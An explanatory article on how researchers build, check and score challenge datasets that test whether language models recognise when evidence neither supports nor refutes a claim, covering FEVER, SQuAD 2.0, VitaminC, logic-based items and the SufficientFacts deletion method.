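# Testing whether language models recognise insufficient evidence: building, checking and scoring challenge datasets

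## What it means for evidence to leave a claim unsettled

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write replies to users. They are commonly used to check a statement against a document, such as a news report or a scientific paper. The document may confirm or contradict the statement, but often it does neither, and a careful reader then reports that the evidence is insufficient. Researchers test whether a language model does the same or picks a verdict anyway by building challenge sets, which are test sets that probe one specific ability or weakness and do not try to mirror ordinary use.

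Take the claim "The Mill Street library is open on Sundays." A notice on the door with the words "Open every day, 10 to 5" supports it, and one with the words "Closed Sundays and public holidays" refutes it. A leaflet about the library's Saturday story hour and its new café leaves the claim unsettled, because it gives no good reason to accept or reject it. "Supported" and "refuted" are decisive verdicts, while "insufficient" is the label for a claim that the given evidence neither supports nor refutes. A model that answers "supported" after reading only the leaflet is guessing, even if the library does open on Sundays.

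### Three formats for one judgement

Researchers pose this judgement in three formats, each with its own vocabulary.

| Task | What the model judges | What it judges by | Decisive answers | Label for insufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | Hypothesis | Premise | Entailment, contradiction | Neutral, or unknown |
| Fact verification | Claim | Evidence | Supported, refuted | Not enough information (NEI) |
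| Reading comprehension | Question | Passage | An answer from the passage | Unanswerable |

Natural language inference grew out of the annual Recognizing Textual Entailment exercise. The *RTE-5 Main Task Guidelines* (2009), written for one round by the US standards agency NIST, define a text as entailing a hypothesis if someone reading the text would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Their example is a news item in which Yahoo announces that it is buying Overture Services for $1.63 billion. The item entails "Yahoo bought Overture" and contradicts "Overture bought Yahoo". It leaves open "Yahoo manufactures cars", and also a hypothesis about exactly how much cash and stock Overture's shareholders will receive per share. The original task had only two answers, entailed or not. The Stanford NLP Group's *RTE3 pilot* added "unknown" to distinguish hypotheses that a text leaves open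 from those it shows to be false.

Later datasets kept the three-way split. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed workers a photo caption and asked for one sentence that is definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that is definitely false. The sentence that might be true is the neutral case. Their example for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" has puppies running to catch a stick.

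In fact verification, the statement is a claim about the world, and the system often has to find the evidence as well as judge it. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) established this format with 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia. Reading comprehension has no statement to judge true or false, so insufficient evidence there means that the passage does not contain an answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) pairs the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" with a passage that mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales but does not name it.

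### A property of the claim and its evidence together

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, write a test item as a triple (*c*, *E*, *y*), where *c* is a claim, *E* is a set of evidence and *y* is a label. The label "insufficient" applies to the pair (*c*, *E*), not to the claim alone, so even a true claim can receive it if the evidence provided fails to establish the claim.

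*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to questions. A context is sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the true answer, and a context that contains a wrong answer can still count as sufficient. The paper also shows that one added detail can change the label. Asked which country Ali lives in, a reader who knows only that "Ali lives in Paris" cannot tell whether this means Paris, France or Paris, Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the reader can infer that the answer is France.

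Two datasets treat the claim "Shakira is Canadian" differently. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators that a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim, since people can hold two citizenships, and labelled it "not enough information". In *AVeriTeC*, a dataset of 4,568 real claims from fact-checking organisations, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) let annotators mark the claim "refuted" based on fuller evidence: her birth in Colombia, Colombian citizenship, residence in Spain, and the lack of any known Canadian connection despite how much is on record about her.

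The difference lies partly in the evidence and partly in the standard of proof. None of the formats demands logical certainty. NIST accepts an inference that is very probable, so "John purchased the book" entails "John paid for the book" even though exceptions are conceivable. Schlichtkrull and colleagues go further and count missing evidence against a claim when a record ought to exist. One claim in their dataset was that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. Annotators found no earlier curfew, but the claim stays at "not enough evidence" because documents about one might never have reached the internet. The guidelines leave borderline cases to the annotator's judgement and advise choosing "not enough evidence" where doubt remains. Any test of insufficiency therefore needs a stated standard, because without one a model and an annotator can agree on every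 fact but choose different labels.

Claims with several parts also need a rule. In *AVeriTeC*, one refuted part refutes the whole claim. If one part is supported and the other is unsettled, the whole claim is unsettled. This is how "and" works in ordinary logic, so a model can go wrong by checking only the easier part of a claim.

### Setting outside knowledge aside

NIST's guidelines include a text about the recovery of an astronaut's space capsule "on the 30th anniversary of mankind's first moon landing". The hypothesis is that mankind first touched the moon in 1969. The correct label is "unknown", even though most readers know the hypothesis is true, because the text does not give the year of the recovery and readers therefore cannot calculate the year of the landing from it.

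Under the rule behind the example, a reader may use common knowledge to understand the text, for instance that a company has a chief executive, but common knowledge alone must never settle the hypothesis. Thorne and colleagues set a similar test, in which annotators had to ask what they would have strong reason to believe if they had only the selected sentences. Bowman and colleagues were less strict and invited workers to use the caption together with "what you know about the world". *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) reports that keeping common knowledge and assumptions out of the judgement was among the biggest difficulties for its trained annotators.

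The rule keeps annotators' labels stable, because people know different things and a label that depends on who read the item is of little use as a standard. For models, the concern is memory. A language model has learned many facts in training and can produce a correct verdict without using the evidence. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35 to 62 percent of the time when the context was insufficient. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) removed the relevant evidence from 300 *AVeriTeC* claims and left only passages written for other claims. The systems tested still gave a decisive verdict on 7 to 14 percent of the claims. Pavlíček and colleagues do not count such a verdict as a clean error, because it may come from memory and may be true. It is still a guess in the sense used above, and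 memory can also be out of date because facts change after training ends.

One can reasonably object to applying the strict rule outside testing. Someone who asks an assistant when people first landed on the moon wants to hear "1969", whatever the attached document contains. Joren and colleagues accept this, and describe the ideal system as one that combines the context with the information already stored in the model. The strict rule suits the narrower purpose of testing whether a model can identify what a particular text establishes.

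### Four ways for evidence to fall short

Evidence can fail to settle the library claim in four quite different conditions:

- **No evidence.** The evidence field is blank or holds a fixed marker such as "no evidence found".
- **Unrelated evidence.** The text is a recipe for rye bread.
- **Related but incomplete evidence.** The text is the leaflet about the Saturday story hour.
- **Conflicting evidence.** The door notice gives Sunday hours, and the town's website lists the library as closed on Sundays.

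A model can recognise a blank field by its format and the recipe by its topic, so it can label both correctly without weighing any evidence. The leaflet is harder because it shares words and subject with the claim, and a model may mistake that overlap for support. Qiu and colleagues call an insufficient item "hard" only when its evidence is closely related to the claim but does not settle it. Many datasets group all four kinds of item under a single NEI label, which Qiu and colleagues treat as a defect because a good score may come entirely from the easy cases.

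Researchers disagree about whether conflicting evidence counts as insufficient. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) uses one "not enough evidence" label for both irrelevant evidence and intricate contradictory evidence, and Joren and colleagues also count a contradictory context as insufficient. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give conflicting evidence its own label. That label also covers claims that are true but misleading, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed. In *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023), a paper on natural language inference, Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato distinguish a "true neutral", where an annotator finds no strong reason for either verdict, from a "conflicting neutral", where there are strong reasons for both. They argue that merging the two has damaged datasets.

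A separate label for conflicting evidence seems the better choice, because someone with the leaflet needs more information, while someone with the notice and the website needs to work out which source to trust. The choice also affects scores, because a model that answers "insufficient" to conflicting evidence is right under the *Factcheck-Bench* scheme but wrong under *AVeriTeC*'s.

### Insufficient evidence and an unsure model

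Whether evidence settles a claim depends on the claim and the evidence, not on how sure a model is. A model may be sure, and right, that the leaflet does not settle the claim about Sunday. It may also be unsure about a claim that a patient reader could quickly settle from a long, badly worded notice.

Insufficient evidence does damage when the model is confident anyway. Qiu and colleagues trained a model on insufficient items that contained only a placeholder, then tested it on 54 hard items that human annotators had confirmed as insufficient. On average, the model gave the insufficient label a probability of 1.3 percent and put nearly all the rest on "supported" and "refuted". A rule that the model should hold back when unsure would have caught few of these errors, because the model was confident.

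"Insufficient" is therefore an answer, and it can be right or wrong. An abstention is a reply that declines to give a decisive verdict or an answer for any reason, such as low confidence, a safety rule or a failure to follow the instructions. Much published work does not separate the two. The reading-comprehension models that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested abstain when the predicted probability that a question is unanswerable passes a set threshold, so a single output covers both. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) adds "unknown" to "true" and "false" explicitly to let the model abstain. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil (2026) has a system choose between support, refute and abstain, with the model's confidence as one basis for abstaining.

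Other systems assign the label through a procedural rule. *MiniVer-V* (2026), on the verification of short videos, describes a system that outputs "insufficient" when its search runs out of candidate evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) distinguishes cases where the judging model abstained from cases where a validation rule overrode its verdict, although the two look identical in the output. Pavlíček and colleagues compare a single model that can return "not enough information" as a verdict with a multi-step procedure that can only abstain, and they score the procedure's abstentions as "not enough information". The procedure is therefore marked correct when it abstains on a claim with insufficient evidence, even though it never judged the evidence insufficient. Readers of published results have to check which of these events a reported "insufficient" refers to.

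### Why guessing matters in use

Evidence is often missing when people most want a verdict. Atanasova and colleagues point to claims so new that no source has documented the relevant facts. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) argue in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* that this is normal for misinformation, which spreads when people want more information than credible sources can provide. One of their examples is the claim that half a million sharks could die for the COVID-19 vaccine. Before fact-checkers took it up, no reliable source had any reason to state that vaccine production would not kill sharks. The fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false premise that the vaccines used a substance harvested from sharks.

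Glockner and colleagues examined how professionals had refuted 75 such claims. The fact-checkers relied on evidence that contradicted the claim itself in only 20 cases, and in 49 they needed to know where the claimant had got the idea. For most new misinformation, a system given only the claim and a set of trusted texts will have insufficient evidence. Once a fact-check appears, the evidence becomes sufficient and the claim's label changes.

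Many fact-checking organisations mark unsupported claims as false, a practice that Schlichtkrull and colleagues told their annotators not to copy. A system that did this in the first hours of a news story would reject true reports along with false ones. Qiu and colleagues consider the opposite error worse, and call confident acceptance of a claim on insufficient evidence the central risk in practice. The user then sees a rumour attached to a source that does not support it.

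### The measures

A small invented count is enough to introduce the usual measures. A model labels 100 items:

| Correct label | Model: supported | Model: refuted | Model: insufficient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 38 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Refuted | 1 | 38 | 1 | 40 |
| Insufficient | 11 | 1 | 8 | 20 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all items that the model labels correctly: 38 + 38 + 8 = 84 out of 100, or 0.84.

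*Precision* for a label is the share of the model's answers with that label that are correct. The model answered "insufficient" 10 times and was right 8 times, so its precision for that label is 0.8.

*Recall* for a label is the share of items that should have that label that the model correctly identifies. The model identified 8 of the 20 insufficient items, so its recall for that label is 0.4.

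*F1* is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. For "insufficient", F1 is 0.533.

*Macro-F1* is the plain average of all the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Here it is (0.844 + 0.950 + 0.533) ÷ 3 = 0.776.

*Kappa* measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If the table compared two annotators instead of a model and an answer key, *p*ₒ would be 0.84 and *p*ₑ 0.38, giving a kappa of 0.74. Fleiss's kappa, a variant, handles more than two annotators.

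Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement when one label dominates. The two annotators who checked 250 candidate items for Qiu and colleagues agreed on 94.4 percent of them, but kappa was only 0.732. Most of the items were insufficient, and because both annotators usually chose that label, they would have agreed on about 79 percent of items by chance.

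## Writing, pairing and editing items that the evidence cannot settle

A test of insufficiency needs items whose evidence falls short in a known way. Existing text is rarely labelled with what it fails to establish, so test builders make the items themselves. Some pay people to write claims that go beyond a text. Others use programs that attach a claim to a new passage, edit the passage or remove part of it. Qiu and colleagues call the method behind a group of insufficient items its construction family. They ask researchers to report scores separately for each family, because each method leaves a different kind of gap and introduces its own typical errors.

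### Items that people write

The large inference datasets get their neutral items from paid writers. For the SNLI corpus, Bowman and colleagues had about 2,500 online workers write sentences for photo captions, without showing them the photos, and collected 570,152 sentence pairs. One worker was given the caption "An older and younger man smiling" and asked for a sentence that might be true of the photo. The worker wrote "Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor." The caption doesn't rule out cats, but it gives no evidence that there are any. Four of the five people who labelled the pair, including its writer, chose "neutral".

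Tying both sentences to one photo also helps with the old problem of deciding whether two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both describe the same sinking, but if there were two sinkings, neither sentence settles whether the other is true. A builder could tell readers always to assume a single event, but then a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would count as contradicting one about someone's lunch. With a photo caption, readers can usually assume that both sentences describe the same scene.

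*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) extended the method to ten kinds of English, including telephone calls, travel guides and government reports. Its corpus, MNLI, has 433,000 pairs. One pair has the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the neutral hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." The premise implies that the speaker eats dairy but gives no reason for it. One of the four readers who checked the pair still labelled it an entailment.

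Items like these test whether a model can tell what a text implies from what merely fits with it. But "might be true" is a loose instruction, and in SNLI readers agreed least on neutral pairs, with a kappa of 0.60 against 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. Writers also fall into habits. *OCNLI* (2020), on a Chinese inference dataset, notes that people tend to take the simplest route, such as negating a sentence to write a contradiction. For a neutral item, an easy route is to add a purpose or detail that the premise lacks, like the cats on the floor. Such habits can leave wording that lets a model predict the label without reading the premise.

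The *OCNLI* team asked writers for three hypotheses per label instead of one, to push them past their first idea, and told them not to reuse more than 70 percent of the premise. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, had programs create candidate pairs and asked people only to label them. Models trained on these pairs did no better on other inference data or on other tasks than models trained on human-written pairs, and the team concluded that having people write the examples was still the best known option.

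### Questions with a decoy in the passage

SQuAD 2.0, the dataset of Rajpurkar and colleagues, gave its writers much stricter instructions. For each paragraph of a Wikipedia article, workers wrote up to five questions that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to concern the same people, places or things as the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a phrase that looked like an answer, which workers then highlighted.

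In the instructions' worked example, a paragraph quotes the United Nations Development Programme's description of decentralisation, and an existing question asks what decentralisation is according to that body. The writer changes "the United Nations Development Programme" in the question to "the local government". The paragraph mentions local government but does not give its view, and the quoted description serves as the decoy.

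Both requirements prevent a program from spotting unanswerable questions with a simple check. Without them, a program could reject an off-topic question by counting the words the question shared with the paragraph, or reject a question asking which company was founded in 1992 because the paragraph named no company. Rajpurkar and colleagues advised workers to spend seven minutes on each paragraph. They discarded the work of anyone who had written 25 or fewer questions on an article, since many people who misunderstood the task gave up early. They ended up with 53,775 unanswerable questions.

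One unanswerable question is "Who discovered *Y. pestis*?" The paragraph reports that Schuenemann and colleagues concluded in 2011 that a variant of this bacterium caused the Black Death, so a hasty reader answers "Schuenemann". For both people and models, roughly half of all wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the highlighted decoy.

The best model tested in 2018 had an F1 score of 85.8 on the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer, but only 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0. F1 measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, and abstaining on an unanswerable question earns full marks. People scored 89.5 on SQuAD 2.0, and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) describes a 2019 system that reached 83 after training on additional, machine-written unanswerable questions.

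Such questions are still difficult for small models. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0 and two other datasets, comparing how strongly each model favoured starting an answer versus an abstention. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, from 11 percent for the best model to 41 percent for the worst.

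SQuAD 2.0 has several kinds of "unanswerable" question. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of them and found that 7 did have an answer in the paragraph. Only 24 were plain cases of missing information, like the one about *Y. pestis*. Most of the others altered a detail from the paragraph, for example by swapping a name or date (21) or using a word of opposite meaning (20). Some rest on a false premise. One asks after which battle Union forces left Jacksonville for good, but according to the paragraph they returned and held the city until the end of the war. Anyone who uses SQuAD 2.0 to measure whether models recognise missing information should first separate the questions that the paragraph contradicts from those it lacks the information to answer.

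### Claims paired with other text

Pairing takes less work than writing, because a program supplies the evidence. Thorne and colleagues needed it for FEVER because some of the claims had no recorded evidence. Annotators took a sentence from Wikipedia, wrote claims based on it and then altered them, for instance by negating them, swapping a name or making them more specific. Other annotators looked for sentences in Wikipedia that supported or refuted each claim and recorded them. If nothing in Wikipedia would settle a claim, they chose "not enough information" and left the evidence field empty, as they did for 35,639 claims in the training set.

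A model that judges claims against evidence needs something in that field. Thorne and colleagues tried two ways of filling it:

- **A random sentence** from anywhere in Wikipedia.
- **A sentence from the nearest page**, meaning the page that a search program ranks as most similar to the claim.

For "Shakira is Canadian", a random draw might produce a sentence about a railway, while the nearest page is likely to be Shakira's own. When the researchers supplied the evidence, their better model labelled 88.0 percent of claims correctly with random sentences and 80.8 percent with sentences from the nearest page. When the system had to find its own evidence, the version trained on random sentences did worse, at 50.4 percent against 52.1 percent. A real search returns related text, which the model trained on random sentences often mistook for support or refutation.

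The published claims have no evidence attached, so later researchers have to make the same choice, and two papers that report results on FEVER may have used different insufficient items. The labels also depend on how thoroughly the annotators searched. The guidelines advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim, and they found only 72 percent of the evidence sentences that experts found without a time limit. Some claims labelled "insufficient" may therefore be settled by evidence on a page that no annotator opened.

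Qiu and colleagues use two stricter kinds of pairing to produce hard items with insufficient evidence. Their main source is SciFact, a dataset of expert-written scientific claims with research abstracts as evidence.

**High-overlap retrieval** uses the claim as a query in BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The program takes the high-ranking texts and removes those known to settle the claim. The remaining texts test whether a model mistakes shared vocabulary for support.

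**Unused sentences from a cited document** come from a paper that the dataset links to the claim. Annotators have marked the sentences that decide the claim, and the builder picks from the others. For example, the claim might be that vitamin D reduces asthma attacks in children, and the evidence might be the sentence giving the number of children enrolled in the trial. Because the paper is relevant to the claim, these items test whether a model mistakes a relevant source for proof.

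The typical flaw of both methods is that the text sometimes settles the claim. Two human annotators checked 250 of these candidates and rejected 10.8 percent, about half because the evidence supported the claim and half because it refuted it. Roughly 12 percent of the items that passed had evidence unrelated to the claim's topic, which left 195 of the 250 as hard insufficient items.

Retrieval from a small pool tends to produce easy items. Rajpurkar and colleagues paired existing SQuAD questions with other paragraphs from the same article, chosen by word similarity. Their best model scored 83.0 on a set built this way, compared with 67.6 on the questions that people had written. Many of the retrieved paragraphs had little to do with the question, and nothing ensured that they contained a decoy.

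### Two versions of the same evidence

Wikipedia edits are another source of material, because an edit can change what a sentence establishes. For *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) collected about 200 million revisions. A trained classifier selected some 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to involve a change of fact, and annotators confirmed 107,056 of them. A group of 70 English speakers then wrote claims about each confirmed edit. Where possible, they wrote one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and another that the new sentence supports and the old one refutes.

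When one edit raised the sales figure for the Toyota Prius from 4.7 to 5.264 million, for example, a claim of more than 5 million sales went from refuted to supported. Other edits only add or remove a fact, so no claim can be refuted by one version of the sentence and supported by the other. For these, the writers used the insufficient label with the version that lacks the fact. One insufficient pair in the VitaminC dataset has the evidence "He won the Premier League in 2018" and the claim "John Stones won both the Premier League and EFL Cup in 2018." The evidence supports the Premier League win but doesn't mention the EFL Cup.

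VitaminC tests whether a model notices a small difference in the evidence. Every claim from a real Wikipedia revision appears with one sentence that supports it and another that refutes it or leaves it open, so a model cannot infer the label from the claim alone. When Schuster and colleagues trained a classifier on these claims without their evidence, it reached 50 percent accuracy, no better than always answering "supported". The two versions of the evidence sentence have the same subject and share most of their words. Both read naturally because Wikipedia's editors wrote them for readers.

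Insufficiency was a fallback in this design, however, and only about 69,000 of the 325,724 pairs from real revisions have that label. None of the other 163,180 pairs, which come from sentences that annotators rewrote, is insufficient. The subjects are uneven too. In a sample of claims from real revisions, 48 percent were about quantities, and about 15 percent of all claims from real revisions were about COVID-19. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) finds that about 47 percent of the real revisions change a number. That makes VitaminC a good source for studying numerical claims, though the paper uses only the supported and refuted pairs.

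The evidence is also very short, typically a single 26-word sentence, so a model never has to establish that a long document omits something. Because many insufficient items come from edits that add or remove a fact, the insufficient version is probably often the shorter one. Anyone copying the method should check whether length alone predicts the label. Atanasova and colleagues used a more direct way to make evidence less informative, which was to delete a phrase from it.

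### A chain with one link missing

Some questions need several facts in sequence, and removing any one of them makes the question unanswerable. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, built about 25,000 questions of this kind by joining simpler ones, each with two to four steps. *ConRAG* (2026), which uses the dataset, explains the rule for joining. Two questions fit together if the answer to the first is a name that appears in the second, and the builders keep the combination only if no later step can be answered without the step before it. One result is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", which has two steps:

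1. Where did Billy Giles die?
2. What currency do people use there?

Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, including one for each step and distractors on similar subjects. Trivedi and colleagues added unanswerable counterparts in a stricter version of the dataset, and Nguyen and colleagues describe these as questions with a supporting document removed. If the missing paragraph is the one that gives the place of Giles's death, a paragraph about the currency may still be there, but nothing connects it to Giles.

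This tests whether a model checks every link or only the last one. The rule for joining matters because many older multi-step questions let a model skip a step. A model limited to single-step reasoning scores 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier datasets of this type.

Removal has two weaknesses of its own. A distractor may contain the missing fact, which leaves the item answerable and its label wrong. The model may also reach the right answer without the link, either because it learned in training where Giles died or because the remaining paragraphs mention only one currency. Such an answer is still a guess, but a grader who sees only the answer cannot tell which of these happened.

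HoVer applies the same idea to claims. Each claim needs two to four sentences from different Wikipedia articles. Atanasova and colleagues explain that the dataset has only two labels, "supported" and "not supported". The second merges "refuted" with "not enough information". For example, one claim is that the single "Reason Is Treason" came from a British band that is not from England. The evidence contradicts this, because the band is Kasabian, an English group formed in Leicester. The item is labelled "not supported", but it would get the same label if the sentence about Kasabian's origin were missing.

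A model that treats every gap as a refutation can therefore get the same HoVer score as one that recognises gaps. No reanalysis of the scores can tell the two models apart, because the answer key does not distinguish refutations from gaps. Qiu and colleagues work around this by taking HoVer evidence and removing a fact the claim depends on, so they know where the gap is. They treat the resulting items only as candidates and did not have people check them.

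### "Unknown" as something one can prove

In all the methods so far, a person has to decide whether the evidence settles the claim. Formal logic can replace that judgement with a proof. FLD and FOLIO are two datasets built on formal logic. A program generates FLD's items from rules of deduction. People wrote FOLIO's items in English, with a translation into logic that software can check. Each item in either dataset gives premises and a conclusion that is true, false or unknown. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, point out that these labels match entailment, contradiction and neutral in natural language inference. They used items with all three labels, including FLD problems that need 1 to 20 steps of deduction.

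A minimal example, invented here, has three lines:

- Every librarian has a key.
- Dana has a key.
- Conclusion: Dana is a librarian.

The correct label is "unknown", and two imagined situations prove it. In both, all librarians have keys and Dana has a key, but Dana is a librarian in the first and a caretaker in the second. Both premises hold in each situation, but the conclusion is true only in the first, so the premises cannot establish the conclusion or its opposite.

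Let *P* be the premises and *h* the conclusion. The label is "true" if *h* follows from *P*, "false" if not-*h* follows from *P*, and "unknown" if neither does. A situation that makes *P* true and *h* false rules out "true", and a situation that makes both *P* and *h* true rules out "false". Finding both situations is a safer way to establish "unknown" than searching for a proof and giving up. In first-order logic, which covers statements such as "every librarian has a key", no procedure can decide in every case whether a proof exists, so a failed search does not show that there is none.

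The label also depends on how missing information is treated. Under an *open world* assumption, a statement that the premises leave out may be true or false. Under a *closed world* assumption, it is false. People read a railway timetable under a closed world assumption, so if it lists no train at 3 a.m., they conclude that none runs. In the example, this assumption would make "Dana is a librarian" false because the premises don't establish it, and "unknown" would no longer be a possible label for simple statements of this kind. A builder who wants insufficient items must therefore adopt an open world assumption and tell the model so, since people often read everyday documents, such as guest lists and price lists, the other way.

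Items from logic test whether a model can work out exactly what a set of statements implies. A program can generate any number of them, at any depth of inference, and their labels are as reliable as the translation between English and logic. They differ from ordinary reading because logic does not accept conclusions that are only "very probably" true. NIST accepts that someone who purchased a book paid for it, but a logical checker returns "unknown" unless a premise states that buyers pay. A model that applies the everyday standard would therefore lose marks for a sensible inference. The premises are also usually few and presented together, so these items are a poor test of whether a model can find the relevant passage in a long report.

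### Context that stays ambiguous until one more sentence

BBQ, a benchmark by Parrish and colleagues, uses insufficient evidence for a different purpose, to measure social bias. Each item is a question about which of two people fits a description, with "unknown" among the possible answers. In one item, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a cab with a phone app, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. The short version doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown". A longer version adds a sentence identifying which of them was struggling, and that person becomes the correct answer.

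A model that picks the grandfather in the short version has used a stereotype in place of the missing fact. The longer version tests whether it still relies on the stereotype when the text names the grandson. BBQ therefore isolates one reason for guessing, which most other insufficient items do not. Its range is narrow, however, because the missing fact is always which of two people fits the description. A model could learn to answer "unknown" whenever a question links a social group to something unflattering. It would then score well on the short versions, and the shortcut would be detectable only on the long ones.

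### Matching the gaps that a system will meet

Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing construction families that mirror the gaps a system will face. A sample of real failures is a good place to start. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examines 800 unanswerable questions in six languages, drawn from two collections of questions that people had asked for their own purposes. For some, the answer existed on the web but the search had not found the right article. Others required combining several facts, were too vague to interpret, or rested on a false premise. These failures call for different test items, and a builder who sorts even a few dozen of a system's own failures this way will know which items to make first.

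| Gap in use | Method that reproduces it |
|---|---|
| Search returns a passage on the right subject that lacks the deciding fact | High-overlap retrieval, or unused sentences from a cited document |
| One of several necessary documents is missing | Removing a link from a chain |
| The source is an earlier or less complete version | Pairs of revisions |
| A user asks for a detail that the document never gives | Written questions with a decoy |
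| A rule applies only if some unrecorded fact holds | Items from logic |
| Two people or things fit the same description | Ambiguous context |

Qiu and colleagues suggest including at least one easy family of items, such as those with blank or unrelated evidence, and one hard family that people have checked. The easy items serve only as a control.

### A settled twin for every unsettled item

Whichever method a builder chooses, each item that the evidence cannot settle should be paired with a version that it can. In a test of 100 claims, each with a settled and an unsettled version, a model that always answers "insufficient" gets 100 of the 200 items right, which looks like a moderate result. If a claim counts only when the model answers both versions correctly, the same model scores zero, and so does one that always answers "supported".

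Twins can share either the claim or the evidence. When they share the claim, as in VitaminC, a model cannot do well by recognising certain claims or by relying on what it remembers about them. When they share the evidence, as when SQuAD 2.0 asks answerable and unanswerable questions about one paragraph, it cannot do well by recognising a certain type of passage. Crossing two claims with two texts gives both protections at once. The library from the opening example can serve again:

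| Claim | Door notice: "Open every day, 10 to 5" | Leaflet on the story hour and new café |
|---|---|---|
| The library is open on Sundays | Supported | Insufficient |
| The library has a café | Insufficient | Supported |

Each claim and each text appears once with each label, so neither predicts the label by itself. The words shared between a claim and a text still predict it, because only the leaflet contains the word "café". The builder could remove this cue by adding a line to the notice such as "Tell us what you think of our plans for a café", which contains the word but does not establish that the café exists.

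Matching the two passages in a pair closely takes effort, but without it the comparison is harder to interpret. Qiu and colleagues paired 114 claims first with evidence that settles them and then with evidence that people had confirmed was insufficient. Their model was less confident in the original verdict when given the insufficient evidence, as it should be. But the two passages could also differ in length, style and level of detail, so the researchers do not attribute the whole change to sufficiency.

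Builders also need to keep twins together when they split the data into training and test sets. If a model is trained on the settled version of a claim, it may repeat the memorised verdict when tested on the unsettled version. Qiu and colleagues give every version of a claim the same group number and keep each group within one set.

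## Deleting part of the evidence: the SufficientFacts dataset

Deleting words from a piece of evidence can leave it insufficient to settle a claim that the full version settles, which gives a matched pair of test items. In 2022, Atanasova and colleagues used this method to build SufficientFacts, a set of claims from FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC whose evidence is missing a sentence or phrase. They tested an earlier generation of models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The method is still worth studying because people judged every item and the dataset records exactly which words are missing.

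### From full evidence to a labelled gap

Atanasova and colleagues first trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on each of the source datasets. These are small language models from 2018 and 2019 that assign a label to a text and do not write replies. The researchers used the evidence sentences that each dataset's annotators had selected, so no search program could add errors. They kept only the test claims that all three models labelled correctly with the full evidence, so every claim started out as supported or refuted, and any error after the deletion was new.

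A program then removed either a whole sentence or one optional constituent, which is a part that can be removed while leaving the sentence grammatical. It used a tagger, which marks each word as a noun, adverb and so on, and a parser, which groups words into phrases. It found dates by matching two standard patterns and removed only part of each date, such as the year. The examples below come from FEVER, with a removable part of each type in bold.

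| Type of deletion | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | *The Endless River* is by a band formed in 1967 | *The Endless River* is an album by Pink Floyd. **Pink Floyd were founded in 1965.** |
| Prepositional phrase | *Unison* was originally released by Atlantic Records | The album was originally released on 2 April 1990 **by Columbia Records** |
| Noun modifier | *Vedam* is a drama film | *Vedam* is a 2010 Indian **drama** film |
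| Adjective modifier | Christa McAuliffe taught social studies | She took a position as a **social** studies teacher |
| Adverb modifier | Richard Rutowski heavily revised a screenplay | The screenplay was **heavily** revised by Rutowski and others |
| Number modifier | Efraim Diveroli was sentenced to federal prison | Diveroli was sentenced to **four** years in federal prison |
| Date modifier | *Colombiana* came out on 1 October 2001 | *Colombiana* is a French action film from 1 October **2011** |
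| Subordinate clause | North Vietnam existed from 1945 to 1978 | North Vietnam was a state **which existed from 1945 to 1976** |

In the *Unison* example, the full sentence refutes the claim because it names a different record company. The shortened sentence gives only a release date, and the annotators judged it insufficient. All three models still gave a decisive verdict, and BERT switched from "refuted" to "supported". In the Diveroli example, deleting the word "four" makes no difference to the claim. Harmless deletions like this provide the settled items required for the test.

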